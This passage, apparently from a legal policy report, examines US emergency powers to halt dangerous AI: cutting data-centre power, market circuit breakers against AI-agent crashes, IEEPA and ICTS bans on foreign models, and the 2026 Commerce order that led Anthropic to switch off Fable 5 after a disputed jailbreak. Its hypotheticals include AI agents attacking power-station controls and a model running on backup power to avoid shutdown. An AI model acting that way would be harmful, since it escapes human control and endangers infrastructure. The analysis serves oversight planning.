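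Texas also has a state law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, that generally requires new sites drawing 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that allows them to be cut off from the grid during a shortage. Unlike the January orders, such a disconnection takes away a site's grid supply. But its purpose is to share out scarce power, so it gives officials no reason to disconnect a data centre when electricity is plentiful.

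### Cutting the power to stop a model

Suppose that in case A, after the developer refuses to withdraw its model, officials ask the secretary of energy to have a utility cut off the data centre where it runs. Section 202(c) offers little support for such an order, because there is no shortage and the section only authorises orders about supplying or moving electricity. In a real shortage, the secretary could argue that ordering "delivery" includes choosing which customers go without power, and a data centre would be an obvious choice. The Michigan ruling makes it much harder to use a shortage as a pretext.

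Cutting the grid supply might not stop the model either, because data centres switch to backup power automatically, as they did in Virginia. The model could keep running until the generators ran out of fuel, and the developer could use that time to move it elsewhere. Cutting off several large sites at once would also risk a voltage surge like the one Virginia's operators had to control.

Section 215A is more promising, but only if the model threatens the grid. If AI agents in a cloud company's data centre were attacking the controls of several power stations, the secretary could order the company itself to shut down the servers, including those on backup power, because orders can bind any "user" of critical electric infrastructure. The section doesn't list the permitted measures, and stopping the source of an attack is a direct way to protect the grid.

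The company could reply that "emergency measures" means changes to how the grid operates. The rest of the section partly supports this argument. For example, it lets companies recover the cost of complying if they cannot do so through the prices they charge for electricity or services. A company whose data centre is connected only to local distribution lines could also deny that it uses the high-voltage system. The government has the better case, because Congress included users as well as owners and operators and left the choice of measures to the secretary's judgement. Still, a cloud company might hesitate to obey. The section protects it from penalties under the Federal Power Act and environmental law but, unlike the DPA, does not expressly protect it from customers who sue over the shutdown.

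The power would be no use in case C if the agents did not attack the grid. If they attacked it from a data centre in another country, officials could not order that data centre to shut down, because section 215A covers only infrastructure within the United States.

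## Emergency powers over financial markets

In case E, AI agents at many firms drive share prices down within minutes. Financial law fits this case much better than the powers over disasters, networks and electricity, which would do little to help. Its triggers depend on what happens to prices and trading, whatever the cause, so a crash driven by AI qualifies as easily as one driven by human panic. The main difficulty is that such a crash could be over before any regulator had drafted an order. Regulators also have very little power over the company that makes the model, although they do have power over exchanges and brokers.

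### Halts that need no decision

US exchanges automatically halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls far enough below its previous close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, sets out the thresholds.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
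| 20 per cent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Options exchanges typically stop trading at the same time, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). Futures on share indexes, contracts whose value rises and falls with the index, have similar limits. They also have a 7 per cent limit on falls when the share market is closed, according to tastylive's *Stock market circuit breakers explained*.

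Individual shares have their own price bands. For most large companies, no trade may take place more than 5 per cent above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Because the band follows the average, it catches sudden falls better than steady ones. A share losing 1 per cent a minute, for example, stays only about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, so it never reaches the edge of the band. If the whole market fell at that pace from 11:00 a.m., the first market-wide halt would come at 11:07. Trading would resume at 11:22, stop again at 11:28, resume at 11:43 and end for the day at 11:50.

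The same crash at 3:40 p.m. would be more dangerous, because only a 20 per cent fall would halt trading across the market, and the price bands for large companies double in width for the last 25 minutes of the day.

Halts can also make people sell sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5 per cent fall and a full closure at 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then dropped the system. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the second threshold, which was only two percentage points away. The American thresholds are further apart, and trading halted at 7 per cent four times in March 2020 without a similar rush to sell before a closure. AI agents that know the thresholds might still race one another to sell before a halt.

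### What regulators can order

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, has three emergency powers under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, each with a different trigger or time limit.

| Power | Trigger | Longest duration | President's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | The SEC thinks the public interest and investor protection require it | 10 business days | None |
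| Suspend all trading | The same | 90 calendar days | Must tell the SEC that he or she does not disapprove |
| Change or impose rules by emergency order | An "emergency" | 10 business days, or up to 30 calendar days if the SEC extends it | Can end the order |

Only the third power requires an emergency. The definition of an emergency includes "sudden and excessive fluctuations of securities prices generally" that threaten fair and orderly markets, or a substantial threat of them. Case E plainly meets this definition. The definition also covers serious disruption to the systems that complete trades, so if the agents in case C disabled those systems, the SEC could act, for example by relaxing settlement deadlines.

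The SEC can act on a threat alone, so it would not have to wait for prices to fall. If it learned that a faulty update had reached a model used by many trading firms, it could restrict their trading before the market opened. Someone would have to tell the SEC about the update and identify the firms using the model.

Section 12(k) does not cover "exempted securities", which include US government bonds. If the agents in case E were selling Treasury bonds instead of shares, the SEC could not use these powers to halt trading in that market.

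The thirty-day limit originated in the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the SEC used an emergency order to make it easier for companies to buy back their own shares. In its report on the *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001), a House committee supported letting such orders run for up to 90 calendar days. Congress settled on 30 when it amended the section in 2004.

Futures have a separate regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). When the CFTC has reason to believe there is an emergency, section 8a(9) of the Commodity Exchange Act lets it order an exchange to take whatever action the CFTC judges necessary to restore orderly trading. An emergency can be market manipulation, a government act that affects a commodity, or any other major disturbance that stops prices from reflecting supply and demand. A price fall caused by AI agents reacting to one another's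 sales fits that last category well. In January 1980, the CFTC used this power to close several grain and soybean futures markets for two days after President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union.

The CFTC can also set temporary levels for margin, the deposit that traders must keep with the exchange's clearing system. The Federal Reserve can request and then order changes to margin on share-index futures to prevent systemic risk, under a provision that OpenJurist reprints. Higher margins protect the exchange against traders who cannot pay, but during a crash they could force those traders to sell even more. Futures exchanges must also adopt their own emergency rules, which lets them act without waiting for a CFTC order.

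The Federal Reserve's larger emergency power is lending. In "unusual and exigent circumstances", section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend to borrowers other than the banks it normally serves. At least five members of its board must normally agree, and the Treasury secretary must approve. Since 2010 it has had to make these loans through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, so it cannot design one to rescue a single failing firm. Borrowers must be solvent, provide collateral, and be unable to get adequate credit from other banks.

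Lending would not stop the agents in case E from selling. It could help afterwards, if securities dealers had lost so much that banks stopped lending to them and the dealers had to sell shares to raise cash. In March 2020 the Fed set up a programme that let the largest dealers borrow against their shares instead of selling them.

### Case E, minute by minute

The crash of 6 May 2010 shows how little time officials would have. Investors were already worried about European debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 2.5 per cent. At 2:32 one firm began using an algorithm to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, which Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, valued at over $4 billion.

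The algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It therefore sold faster as trading volume rose. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. The regulators' final report found that these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

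Case E could develop in much the same way, with every program doing what its owner intended. The table compares the course of the 2010 crash with the present rules. It is only a guide, because the price bands did not exist then and would have changed how the crash unfolded.

| Time | What happened in 2010 | What could act now |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The large sale begins | No automatic halt, and no obvious reason for the SEC to step in |
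| 2:41 to 2:45 | S&P 500 futures fall more than 5 per cent | Pauses in single shares as their prices follow; the SEC's definition of an emergency is probably met |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's own system pauses trading for five seconds, after which futures start to recover | The same kind of pause |
| About 2:46 | The S&P 500 passes 7 per cent below its previous close, on the way to a low of 8.6 per cent | A 15-minute market-wide halt |
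| About 3:00 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels | The halt is about to end |
| After 4:00 | The market has closed | Realistically, the first orders from the SEC or CFTC |
| That night or later | Regulators begin to investigate | Emergency lending, if dealers cannot borrow |

The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to finish 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the firm behind the large sale sold from 2:32 to 2:51, which means it was still selling four minutes after the low.

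The market-wide thresholds in force during the 2010 flash crash were too high to stop trading. Today's 7 per cent threshold would have stopped it for about as long as the crash and recovery took. Price bands would have prevented the strangest trades, in which shares of well-known companies sold for a penny because nobody else was offering to buy them.

The law allows officials to act much earlier than the table suggests. The SEC could lawfully issue an emergency order at 2:45. But commissioners would first have to learn of the fall, decide it was more than ordinary bad news, agree on an order and send it to the exchanges. Suspending all trading would take longer, because the SEC must hear from the president and, unless that is impracticable, consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the CFTC. These powers are therefore better suited to a crash that resumes after each halt or continues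 the next morning.

### What the 2008 short-selling ban achieved

The best evidence on how an emergency order affects share prices comes from the 2008 financial crisis. On 18 September, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC used section 12(k) to ban short sales of 799 financial companies' shares. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Exchanges later added more companies to the ban, which lasted until 8 October.

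*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) found that the ban cut short selling of large companies' shares by about 77 per cent. But the market for those shares became much worse, with wider gaps between buying and selling prices and sharper price swings during the day. *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2013) compared bans across many countries and found that they failed to support prices, except possibly for US financial shares. Even that exception is doubtful, because the US government announced its bank rescue plan at almost the same time as the ban. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, said at the end of 2008 that the costs of the ban appeared to outweigh its benefits.

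An emergency ban on selling by AI agents could go wrong in the same way. Some of the firms using the agents would be the market's regular buyers, and a firm whose agents are allowed to buy but not sell has good reason to stop buying. The SEC had to exempt some professional dealers from the 2008 ban for similar reasons. A short halt avoids part of this problem, because it stops everyone at once and gives buyers time to return.

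### Do AI agents trade alike?

Case E depends on agents at separate firms making the same decision at the same time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested this in a simulated market whose traders were language models of differing ability. The more capable models behaved more alike. Adding more of them made the market less risky when their shared reasoning was accurate, but when they all received the same misinformation, their similarity created a risk that spreading the trading across more agents could not remove.

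This suggests that a false report is more likely to cause case E than a badly made model is. Real markets also include people and older kinds of trading programs, which might buy when the language models sell.

Few firms have given AI agents that much freedom so far. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80 per cent of respondents to the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control. Some 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The survey covers financial services generally, so the share of firms that let agents trade may be lower.

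Regulators expect this to change. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, warned that shared models and a small number of suppliers could make institutions act alike and deepen a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, whether alone or in groups. The Bank is also working on BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which puts language models in charge of investments in a simulated market, partly to find out which interventions change their behaviour.

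### Who could switch off the model?

Suppose investigators find that most of the agents in case E run on the same general-purpose model. The SEC's emergency orders can restrict any matter already "subject to regulation" under the securities laws. That includes the trading orders brokers send to exchanges, so the SEC could forbid brokers from sending any trading order generated by the model. Hedge funds trade through brokers, so the ban would also cover their agents. The CFTC could direct futures exchanges to refuse such trading orders.

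If regulators told brokers to block trades by a particular AI model, the brokers would struggle to comply, because an order to sell shares normally identifies the firm that sent it but not the model behind the decision. The model might also make only part of that decision, choosing what to sell while an ordinary program sets the timing. Regulators would find it more practical to name the firms using the model and have their brokers or the exchanges block them, though they would first have to work out which firms those were.

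A firm can usually switch off its own trading system faster than anyone else can, if it realises something is wrong. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders and lost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In case E, each agent would appear to be working properly, so no firm would have the same warning.

The SEC has less power over the developer. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model is not a broker or an exchange merely because traders use it, and section 12(k) gives the SEC no clear power to order it to shut the model down. Officials would have to ask the developer to do so or use the separate, disputed powers for withdrawing a deployed model. Even a willing developer might hesitate, because cutting off the model during a crash would stop the selling but also remove any buyers that depended on it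 and leave firms with investments that nobody was managing.

In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such switches would restrict trading but leave the models running for their other customers. They could work faster than an emergency order only if regulators had decided beforehand what would trigger them and which firms they would stop.

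## Blocking foreign AI models and services

The US government has far more power over a foreign AI company than over an American one. Under IEEPA, the law behind most US sanctions, a president could within a day order Americans to stop dealing with an AI service that a foreign company runs on its own computers. IEEPA is much less useful against an open-weight model that people have already copied, and it is poorly suited to use against a developer based in the United States.

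### What the president must find

To use this power, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Congress did not define the quoted phrase, and judges have rarely questioned a president's view that a threat is unusual enough. In case D, a foreign company built and published the dangerous model, so the president could easily say that a substantial part of the threat comes from abroad, even if some of the people misusing the model are American.

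Another limit is that the president's orders can restrict dealings in property only if a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest in it. A foreign company that sells subscriptions to its own chatbot plainly has such an interest. For a downloaded copy of a model, the government would argue that the company still holds the copyright or has rights under its licence. That argument is plausible because Treasury's sanctions rules define "interest" very broadly, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The case for a foreign interest would be weaker still if the company had given up every right in the model.

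Where both conditions hold, the president may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" a wide range of dealings, according to the Center for American Progress's survey of federal powers over AI, *The White House*. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Civil penalties can apply even to people who did not know they were breaking the rules.

### What Treasury and Commerce can each do

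Treasury's main tool is sanctions against a named company or person. Americans must stop dealing with the target and freeze its property, usually from the day of the announcement. In case D, banks would refuse payments to the company and American cloud providers would stop renting it computers. Treasury can grant exceptions by licence, for example to security researchers who need to test the model. Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

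The president might not need a new emergency declaration, though one about the model in case D would be safer. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, and Bullock and colleagues describe how President Biden relied on it in 2023 for a plan to make American cloud companies check their foreign customers' identities. Publishing a model is not itself a cyberattack, so to use the 2015 emergency against the company in case D, Treasury would probably have to connect the company to attacks that other people carried out.

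The Commerce Department can ban a technology as well as dealings with its maker. Its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) cover any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of certain foreign technology, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The word "use" matters most for case D, because someone who downloaded the model months ago may never deal with the company again.

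### Are a chatbot's answers "informational materials"?

An exception in IEEPA, the Berman Amendment, could defeat an order against an AI model. Congress passed the amendment in 1988 and widened it in 1994 because it wanted sanctions to stop money and goods without stopping ideas. The amendment denies the president power to restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and "informational materials" in any format, including films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds.

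The exception helped defeat the first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. On 6 August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to order a ban on dealings with its owner, to begin 45 days later. The Commerce Department then listed the forbidden transactions, starting with downloads from app stores. On 27 September, hours before the download ban was due to begin, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked it. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not videos. Nichols thought the ban would still restrict the exchange of informational materials indirectly, which the amendment also forbids.

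On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked further restrictions in a case brought by three people who made TikTok videos, and Nichols did the same on 7 December. These were preliminary rulings by trial judges. President Biden withdrew the order in June 2021 before any appeals court had decided the question. (The 2025 Supreme Court decision on TikTok concerned a separate law that Congress had passed against the app.)

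A foreign chatbot's answers arguably qualify for the same protection as other informational materials, since they are text that carries information across the border. Harvard Law Review notes that a challenger to the June 2026 order against Anthropic has already argued that the company's model outputs are informational materials. Calling the target a "service" would not necessarily help the government, since it tried something similar with TikTok without success.

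The government's best reply is that a chatbot's answer does not exist until the user asks for it. Treasury's rules protect only materials fully created before the transaction. In 2011 a federal appeals court accepted that limit when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian businesses. The software could be adapted to each customer's needs, which makes it a useful comparison for a chatbot. But the court deferred to Treasury's reading of the law, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a court today would have to interpret the amendment itself.

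Treasury's test is more favourable to downloadable weights because they exist in full before anyone downloads them. A file of weights is also like a compact disk in some ways, but nobody can learn from weights by reading them, as they could with a book. Bullock and colleagues make a related point about free speech, that weights tell a computer what to do and do not communicate with people. They consider it unsettled whether the exception covers the transfer of weights.

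The government would find it easier to defend an order blocking only a foreign company's AI agent service than a ban on a chatbot's answers. An agent that logs in to an American customer's computers and changes files there is doing more than supplying information.

### The ICTS rules, step by step

The ICTS rules began in May 2019 with Executive Order 13873, in which President Trump declared an emergency over foreign threats to American communications technology and gave the secretary of commerce the power to act on it. Commerce issued interim rules on 19 January 2021 and replaced them with a final version that took effect on 4 February 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securing the ICTS Supply Chain* (2024).

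The rules apply only to technology from companies owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". The 2024 rules list China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. They would therefore not cover a dangerous model from France, although the president could still act against it directly under IEEPA. To block a Chinese model, Commerce would have to find that it posed an undue or unacceptable risk, such as a risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure.

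The first final determination under the order concerned Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software (Squire Patton Boggs, 2024). The table shows how the case proceeded.

| Step | What Commerce does | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Takes up a case from another agency or starts its own | The Justice Department referred the company in 2021 |
| Review | Examines the foreign link and the risk, and consults other agencies | 2021 to 2023 |
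| Initial determination | Proposes a ban or conditions and invites a reply, normally within 30 days | October 2023 |
| Final determination | Consults again, then allows the transactions, forbids them or sets conditions | Commerce announced a ban on 20 June 2024 |
| Ban on new sales | Enforces the decision | From 20 July 2024 |
| Ban on updates | Enforces the decision | From 29 September 2024 |

The whole process took around three years, far too long for an emergency. Even after Commerce decided, Kaspersky could supply updates to American customers for another 101 days. Some of that delay was deliberate, to give customers time to find other antivirus software. The 2021 version of the rules set a target of 180 days for a final decision, which the secretary could extend in writing. Commerce could act faster in a crisis, but the crisis could be over before a company's 30 days to reply ran out.

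The president could act faster by issuing a new IEEPA order, as Trump did with TikTok, and could make it take effect at once. But the government would have a thinner record to show a judge. In his December 2020 ruling, Nichols also faulted Commerce for failing to consider obvious alternatives to a ban. In case D, a president could reasonably use IEEPA to suspend the hosted service on the first day and ask Commerce to start the slower process for a lasting ban.

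Commerce let people keep using the Kaspersky software they already had. Banning its use was unnecessary because antivirus software becomes much less useful without updates on new threats. An open-weight model can keep doing whatever made it dangerous without updates, so a similar order would accomplish much less.

### What the government has done about Chinese models

As of early December 2026, the United States has banned some Chinese AI from government computers but not for the general public. Some of the earliest bans came from the states. On 11 February 2025, Virginia's governor barred DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI, from state devices and state-run networks (Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks*, 2025). Texas and New York also restricted it, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments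 Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), and the Commerce Department told its staff not to use DeepSeek on work equipment.

The broadest measure so far is a Department of Homeland Security order dated 24 July 2026, which became public on 19 October. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them, along with other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems (Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

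That order rests on a 2018 federal purchasing law, not IEEPA, and the law grew out of a 2017 directive to remove Kaspersky from government systems, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The ban affecting Kaspersky's customers outside the government came seven years later. DeepSeek may never face a ban that broad, but the comparison shows that a ban on government devices is a poor basis for predicting whether or when other users will face one.

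Commerce has also considered putting DeepSeek on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. An interagency committee approved the listing in 2025, but the administration had held it back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). Because the list is an export control, a listing would do less to block American access to a Chinese lab's technology than ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) suggests. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is already listed, and Americans can still download its weights.

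In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that officials had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over distillation (training a model on another model's answers) if it amounted to theft of American technology. Such sanctions could punish a company for how it built its model, even if the model was not dangerous.

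Banning everyone from using Chinese models would now be disruptive. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, and the coding company Anysphere built one of its models on a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. A US government website also used a Chinese model to help people search proposed regulations.

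### Case D: stopping the service and the copies

Recent events make case D easy to imagine. In its report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House committee on China, describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

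If a Chinese company publishes a model and also offers it through its own website, the US president can forbid Americans to pay for the hosted service and American companies to support it. App stores and cloud providers would probably obey within hours. A determined user could still reach the website through a foreign connection, but most businesses would stop using the service. The main legal risk to such a ban is the Berman Amendment.

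The copies are harder to stop, and what officials can do depends on who has them.

| Act | Can an order forbid it? | Would the order work? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for the company's hosted service | Yes, unless the Berman Amendment protects the answers | Mostly |
| Offering the weights on an American download site | Probably, with a stronger Berman objection | Copies would stay available abroad |
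| Running the model for customers on an American cloud | Probably, if the foreign company still has an interest in it | Quite well, because there are few large cloud providers |
| Running an old copy on one's own computer | Arguably, on the same condition | Poorly, because officials would rarely find out |
| Using an altered copy under a new name | Less certain | Very poorly |
| Using a copy abroad with no American involvement | Generally no | No |

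The third row is the most promising. Airbnb, for example, says that it runs Chinese models only through approved American service providers. An order to those providers would stop much of the commercial use without searches of private computers. Officials would need to know which models were derived from the banned one, and the House committees found that renamed and altered copies are hard to trace. The order would also have to cover those copies. The DeepSeek order tries to, but an agency can remove a product only if it knows that the product contains a banned model.

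Even if a ban on use could not recall the model, anyone who knowingly kept a banned copy running could face IEEPA's penalties, which would give companies a strong reason to search their own systems. Using the model to break into computers is already a crime without an emergency order. The threat of punishment matters less to an attacker abroad whom American police cannot reach.

*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) argues that a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because model weights can be downloaded. This is a convincing reason not to expect a ban to recall copies people already have. It is a less convincing objection to a narrower order requiring cloud providers and download sites to block a new model, which could slow its spread while people repaired the flaws it exploits. Such an order would be much more effective if issued quickly,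 because far fewer copies would be in circulation on the day of release than a month later.

Any such order should also exempt defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used a GLM model to analyse the July intrusion.

### Why the power does not fit an American developer

In case A, an American company made the model, owns its weights and sells it to Americans. IEEPA is therefore hard to apply, because it requires both a threat that originates at least substantially abroad and a foreign interest in the property. Officials could argue in three ways that a foreign connection exists, but none would justify withdrawing the model from everyone.

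Officials could start with the developer's foreign users. If foreign hackers are using the jailbreak, much of the threat comes from abroad, and the president could probably stop the developer from serving them. Bullock and colleagues suggest that IEEPA might also support requiring safety evaluations before an American company sells subscriptions overseas. But power over foreign customers' accounts would not extend to Americans' accounts. In practice, an order about foreigners can still cut off Americans. When Commerce used export law in June 2026 to tell Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two models, the company removed both models for everyone. A developer that could check its customers' nationality could legally keep serving Americans.

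Foreign investors are a weaker basis for using these powers on a model. If a foreign fund owns 5 per cent of a developer, the president could freeze those shares in an emergency, but under ordinary company law the fund does not own any of the model. The government could cite a 2002 appeals court decision that let Treasury freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, because foreigners had a beneficial interest in them. But that charity held its money to help people overseas, while a developer owns its model to run its own business. Treasury does treat a company as blocked when sanctioned people own at least half of it, but that is a much stricter test than having some foreign shareholders. An investor's nationality also doesn't make the jailbreak a foreign threat.

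The Center for American Progress suggests exploring another possibility, that a model's dependence on foreign-made chips might be enough for IEEPA to apply. That argument is too broad, because nearly every computer contains foreign parts and IEEPA would then cover almost the whole American economy. The chips are also not the source of the danger in case A, and a manufacturer that has sold a chip outright normally keeps no interest in it. Judges would probably be wary of such a reading after the Supreme Court refused to let the president use IEEPA for tariffs.

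The ICTS rules do not fill the gap because they concern technology from foreign adversaries. Harvard Law Review calls the executive order behind them an "ill-fitting basis" for the June action because it was designed for imports. If a company in Beijing owned or controlled the developer in case A, Commerce could use the rules against a model made in California. Officials would need a different law for an independent American developer.

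## Ordering a US developer to withdraw a deployed model

No federal statute clearly lets an agency order an American developer to withdraw a general-purpose model because it is dangerous, although the EU's AI Act does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless got Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide by ordering it to block foreign nationals from using them. The order's basis in export law was disputed, and that law gave officials no power over American users. Bills now in Congress would create a direct power to shut models down, but the best known would probably not have covered the June dispute or the July break-in at Hugging Face.

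### Why product recall laws don't help

Congress has let agencies act against dangerous products one type at a time, and it has never added general-purpose models to the list.

| Product | What the government can do | Why a general-purpose model falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a manufacturer to notify owners and fix a safety defect | It is neither a vehicle nor a vehicle part |
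| Medicines | The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug is an imminent hazard to public health | It needs no approval that anyone could suspend |
| Consumer goods | The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company, after a hearing, to stop selling a product and offer a repair, replacement or refund | The law covers "articles" for personal use, and a model running on its maker's servers is more like a service |

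Some AI products fall under such laws. Software that drives a car counts as vehicle equipment, and software sold to diagnose cancer is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration can recall. But a developer sells a general-purpose model for no particular use, so none of these agencies is responsible for it.

The Federal Trade Commission has the broader power to ask a court to stop an unfair business practice. In case A, it could argue that selling a model with a known jailbreak is unfair to the people whose computers the attackers break into. An appeals court accepted in 2015 that a hotel group's poor data security could be unfair, but the victims in that case were the company's own customers. The Commission would also have to show that the harm outweighed the model's benefits to everyone else, which would be difficult in the first days of a crisis.

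### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order did not create a power to make a developer withdraw a deployed model, because only Congress could do that.

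Under section 3(c), nothing in the section on this review authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to that section of the order, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing authority. Commerce could therefore demand an export licence ten days later without contradicting the order.

The possibility of another such demand makes the review less voluntary. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In July he told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process set out in the order, according to S&P Global (2026).

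### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to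 comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

According to the administration, Anthropic could have avoided this. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its defences. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber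 weapon".

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and which had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests showing that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do that too.

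Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the jailbreak was, though that evidence comes from its own tests. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported its view in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). The government has published no evidence for its view. Kessler testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, is responsible for such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after the fix and found them extraordinarily strong. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to cooperate, because the only accounts of its conversations with the government come from the two sides.

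### The undertakings that ended it

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

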